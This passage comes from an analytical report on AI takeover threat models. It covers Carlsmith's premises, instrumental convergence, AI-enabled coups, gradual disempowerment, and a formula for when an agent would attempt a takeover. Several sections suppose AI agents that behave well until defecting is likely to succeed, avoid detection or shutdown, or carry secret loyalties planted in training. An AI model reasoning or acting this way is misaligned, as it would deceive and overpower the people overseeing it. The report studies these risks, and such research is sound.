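| Competition for the same profits | Only while the agent is ahead. | Jane Street said its profits from a strategy in India halved when a competitor began using it. |
| Limited demand | Yes, if the agent can keep finding new markets or products. | Jane Street kept growing by adding markets, but Google+ failed against Facebook. |
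| Coordination overhead | Yes for work that divides easily, much less for steps that depend on one another. | In tests by Kim and colleagues, the best teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis and 39% worse at planning in Minecraft. |
| Detection risk | Unclear. AI could help both the agent and its investigators. | The OECD expects AI to help find cartels, but companies can imitate competition. |
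| Political opposition | Little so far. | Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were only slightly more persuasive. |
| Research that gets harder | Yes, but progress accelerates only if *r* is high enough. | Forethought cites a range of 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision. |
| Scarce chips and electricity | Slowly. Better software needs fewer chips, but factories and grid connections take years. | IDC expects memory to stay scarce until the second half of 2028, as Gangwar reports. |
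| Rivals that catch up | Only if the agent improves faster than its discoveries spread. | Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. |

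## Which arguments about AI takeover do these limits weaken?

Arguments that AI could take over the world have several premises, and limits on growth affect only some of them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out six premises about the years to 2070 and gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% |
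| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
| Some agents seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% |

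The product of these numbers is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Companies now build and sell capable agents, so the first two numbers look low. Setting both to 100% would raise the product to about 10%.

Frictions mainly affect the fifth premise. If they reduced its probability from 40% to 10%, Carlsmith's original total would fall from 5% to 1.3%. But the fifth premise assumes that AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage. An agent caught after its first theft never reaches that point, so evidence that authorities catch small-scale attempts counts against the fourth premise instead. The fifth depends on frictions, such as scarce chips or a coalition of rivals, that still hold back agents too large or too skilful for early frictions to stop.

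Carlsmith doesn't assume that an agent seeking power will get it. He notes that chip factories cost billions of dollars, that large projects are hard to hide, and that an AI hacker would face the defences of its own time, which other AIs might have improved. A laboratory could easily shut down a system that tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, though a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to remove. Serious incidents could also lead to product recalls, new laws or bans, much as accidents slowed the spread of nuclear power. These responses take time, so they would protect people least if AI were improving itself rapidly.

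### Power that is useful and power that is worth the cost

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence. One is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power. The strongest is that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, and he thinks its defenders have established only weaker ones.

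Thorstad applies this to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved, roughly, that an agent whose goals we know nothing about is more likely to prefer a choice that keeps more options open. Being shut down leaves no options, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad replies that we could offer the agent a "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there. If that is right, the danger has an easy fix. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting options is a poor way to predict what agents do. Either way, we can't infer from an agent's preference for keeping options open how much harm it would do to keep them.

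Frictions don't affect the weakest of the three claims, since another dollar is useful however hard it is to get. They count against the strongest one, because they make each further step towards domination harder. They would also restrain an agent with no scruples, while Thorstad's objection doesn't apply to such an agent. His evidence about AI values includes the refusal of OpenAI's GPT-4o to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, which is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it had the power to do such things.

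Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence, but he finds that it predicts much more about some agents than others. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected value would turn this power down if gaining it required no sacrifice, because the agent could then bring about whatever outcome it wants most.

Smaller amounts of power are often impossible to rank without knowing the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that likes every outcome but one would choose the first, because it guarantees a good result. An agent that likes only one outcome would choose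 the second, because the first would raise that outcome's chance to only about 11%.

Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney thinks it may be of little use for predicting what agents do in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power. An AI with steeply diminishing returns would be in the same position, and we would have to know its goals to predict whether it would make a bid for power. It might still do so, since many people have risked everything for power in a world where nobody could have all of it.

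### Factories, frozen accounts and sanctions

In some takeover scenarios, a single AI starts with an internet connection and acquires overwhelming weapons within a few years. Critics object that these scenarios treat intelligence as the only thing in short supply. Weapons also need factories, materials and repeated testing, and the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. An AI that couldn't do the physical work itself would have to recruit people, without the personal presence that helped past leaders win followers. If it paid them, governments could freeze its money. If it controlled territory, governments could blockade it and impose sanctions, which have caused problems even for Vladimir Putin, who already had a large country and an army.

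Defenders of takeover scenarios reply that slow human projects don't show how fast a much better engineer could work. People who race to finish video games are far faster than other good players because they know exactly what to do. A more intelligent researcher might need fewer experiments, and would need only one of many possible technologies to work. They add that an AI could learn about people from millions of conversations and then rule through a human leader, as royal advisers have sometimes done.

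The reply about speed is partly persuasive. The F-35's schedule reflected politics and budgets as well as engineering, and in 1940 an American company built the first airframe of the P-51 Mustang fighter in under four months. But that company already had a factory, skilled workers and a paying customer. And the fastest video game players learn their routes through thousands of attempts at a game that never changes, while people developing a new weapon can't practice that way.

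Asset freezes and sanctions are less effective against an actor backed by a state, as North Korea's hackers have shown. The critics' case is therefore strongest against scenarios in which a lone AI starts with little, works in secret and has to win quickly. Other arguments for concern do not assume all of these conditions.

### How much power is enough?

An agent could reach a limit on its growth and still have enough power to be dangerous, but trading alone wouldn't pay for an army that could defeat everyone else's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending at about $2.7 trillion in 2024, so the imaginary day trader's $170 billion would cover about three weeks of it.

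However, an agent might not need to match other armies. An AI that could threaten enough destruction might deter attacks on its computers, much as nuclear weapons protect a small country. People could then identify the AI but not switch it off, although they could still refuse to sell it chips.

North Korea can deter an invasion, but it can't make other countries obey. This argument is therefore a good reason to worry about an AI that wants to be left alone or is willing to cause mass destruction. It is a weaker reason to expect an AI to run the world, unless safety from attack gives it time to keep gaining power.

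### Many agents, each below its limit

Takeover doesn't require one AI to dominate all the others. Carlsmith draws an analogy with chimpanzees, which have little say in their own future even though no single person or institution rules the world. On this view, takeover depends on how much AIs control in total.

That total could grow quickly. Estimates in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines imply that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equivalent to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Forethought's figure of hundreds of thousands is about a thousand times lower, so the initial number of copies is very uncertain. But the owners could increase it by using the copies' earnings to buy more computers.

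Limits on individual AI agents don't necessarily limit a population of them. The population could keep growing as new agents entered new lines of business, much as the stock market grows faster than the average company. But if the agents all traded on the same information, they would reduce one another's profits.

The agents would also have to end up on the same side. In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024), Matthew Barnett doubts that they would. He expects AIs to have different goals and little reason to unite against humans, so a future war might have AIs and people on both sides. Erich Grunewald replies that early humans also fought one another and had no common leader, yet the Neanderthals still died out, largely because of human activity. Barnett accepts that one population can displace another in this way but denies that this is the normal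 result. The Neanderthal case at least shows that a group can displace another without a common plan.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of the takeover argument that doesn't involve a plan. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. The paper quotes a similar account by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which institutions hand over control because automation lets them act faster and fully automated companies prefer to deal with one another.

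Most of the frictions in this report offer little protection here. Everyone can see the automation, so there is nothing to detect, and each company has a reason to welcome it. Coordination overhead could even speed the process up, since companies that automate spend less time waiting for human approval.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human institutions decay. If courts, power grids or chip suppliers stopped working properly, AI development would probably slow too. This is a serious objection to scenarios in which society falls apart early, but less so if the economy keeps working while people lose influence over it, or if AIs can run the supply chains themselves by the time people no longer can.

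### Seizing power that already exists

Someone who takes over a government doesn't have to build up its wealth or its army. In their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to seize power. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

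Even dictators depend on other people today. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders, so anyone planning a coup has to persuade many of them to cooperate. If AI systems did those jobs, the plotters would need to control only the AI. That would remove a check that has protected people from their own rulers, even if it made no one richer.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three routes to seizing power. Plotters could turn a country's armed forces against its government, an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks on their power, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled force. Only the private group would have to pay for weapons, find factories and hide its force as it grew. The other two routes work through institutions that already have weapons and factories. Developers could also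 give an AI secret loyalties during training, which would make a plot harder to notice.

A coup could also be far quicker than growth. The $1 million agent with an exponent of 0.85 took two centuries to reach 5% of the world's resources, whereas a group that seized power in the United States would control a country that produces about a quarter of the world's output. Khodorkovsky's fate suggests that control of a state can be worth more than a fortune, because the police answered to his opponent.

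A coup's leaders would still face frictions abroad, because other countries would have armies and the coup might give them a reason to form a coalition. A coup is also a human takeover, at least at first, but a LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that it could easily become an AI takeover. Plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use other people to supervise those systems. An AI with its own goals might then keep the power it had taken.

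### What an agent gains by waiting

An AI doesn't age, so it might accept growth that would be too slow for a person. Carlsmith notes that agents with long-term goals might behave well for years after people start using them, then change course when they have a better chance of success.

Patience helps an agent only if its share is still rising. With an exponent of 0.9, the $1 million agent owned half of everything after about 83 years, but with an exponent of 0.5, its share peaked while still tiny.

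A covert agent would also have to avoid detection throughout. If it had a 15% chance of being caught each year, its chance of lasting 83 years would be about one in 700,000. If the yearly risk were 1%, its chance of lasting that long would be 43%. Its owners might replace it with a newer model long before then, and rivals that kept improving would soon overtake an agent that did not. The agent would also need to care about the distant future. Carlsmith's 2024 essay calls this a weak point in the usual argument, because training an AI to make money over the next year doesn't obviously give it goals that extend over centuries.

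An AI that gains power slowly and lawfully avoids the risk of detection. Barnett argues that selling its services and saving the proceeds would usually be a better plan for an AI than a war it might lose. He isn't very worried by the possibility that AIs might eventually own almost all the world's wealth this way. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to him, is more worried, because AIs that had gained control peacefully could then use lawful means to reduce people's rights and numbers. Frictions that make violence a poor strategy may therefore change how an agent seeks power without reducing how much it seeks.

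### When more resources are worth little

Diminishing returns can also apply to what an agent wants. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models when an agent would take resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about. The model divides the world into separate regions, and the agent's actions in each one can use up or produce resources. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions that replaces all the resources it uses and produces extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

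Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the resources from a "cheap lunch" in one region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan includes taking something from that region. This holds even if the agent cares about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there. It would trade with people in the region only while trade brought in more than force would.

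The proofs don't show that an AI could take things from people using few resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a powerful enough AI could, because every square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day (roughly 3 kilowatt-hours). But to collect that energy, the AI would have to overcome whoever lived there. Frictions matter in this model because they can greatly increase the resources needed to gain more. The agent in the model also chooses the best plan knowing how it will turn out, whereas a real takeover attempt could fail.

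Carlsmith's 2024 essay adds that risk. In simplified form, an agent attempts a takeover if

`p × T + (1 − p) × F > S`

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, *T* is how much it values success after allowing for anything it dislikes doing along the way, *F* is how much it values the result of failing, and *S* is how much it values its best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith points out that the usual argument assumes *p* is close to 100%, so even a slight preference for ruling the world is enough to motivate a takeover attempt. Bostrom's paperclip-making agent might well forgo extra checks if taking over the world carried a 1% chance of losing its paperclips.

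Suppose an agent could peacefully own 1% of the world's resources, while a successful takeover would give it everything and a failed one would leave it with nothing. The table shows how likely success would have to be for the agent to attempt a takeover.

| How the agent values resources | Value of owning 1%, compared with owning everything | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 1% | 1% |
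| By the square root of the amount | 10% | 10% |
| By the tenth root of the amount | 63% | 63% |

If its peaceful share were only 0.01%, the agent in the middle row would risk a takeover at a 1% chance of success. Frictions that slow lawful trade and investment can therefore encourage a takeover by making the peaceful alternative worth less, while those that make force less likely to succeed discourage one.

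Developers might try to train an AI to value extra resources very little. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes statements for an AI to adopt, such as that it is "content with enough". One of them values a gain of *x* dollars at

`u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)`

An agent that followed this formula would rather have $70 for certain than a 50% chance of owning the whole world, even if it would lose nothing by failing. It would also rather have $461 for certain than a 99% chance of owning the world.

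This restraint depends on the training working, and even then it would cover only the AI's own resources. When the AI manages money for somebody else, it follows that person's attitude to risk, so it could be as ambitious as its most ambitious user. The developers or the company using the AI can also change the 0.01.

An easily satisfied agent may still have a reason to seek power. Tarsney observes that such agents particularly want to protect themselves against the few outcomes they consider terrible. If one of those outcomes is losing the modest share it already has, the agent might try to gain enough power that nobody could take that share away. It would have much less reason to do so if the share were already secure.
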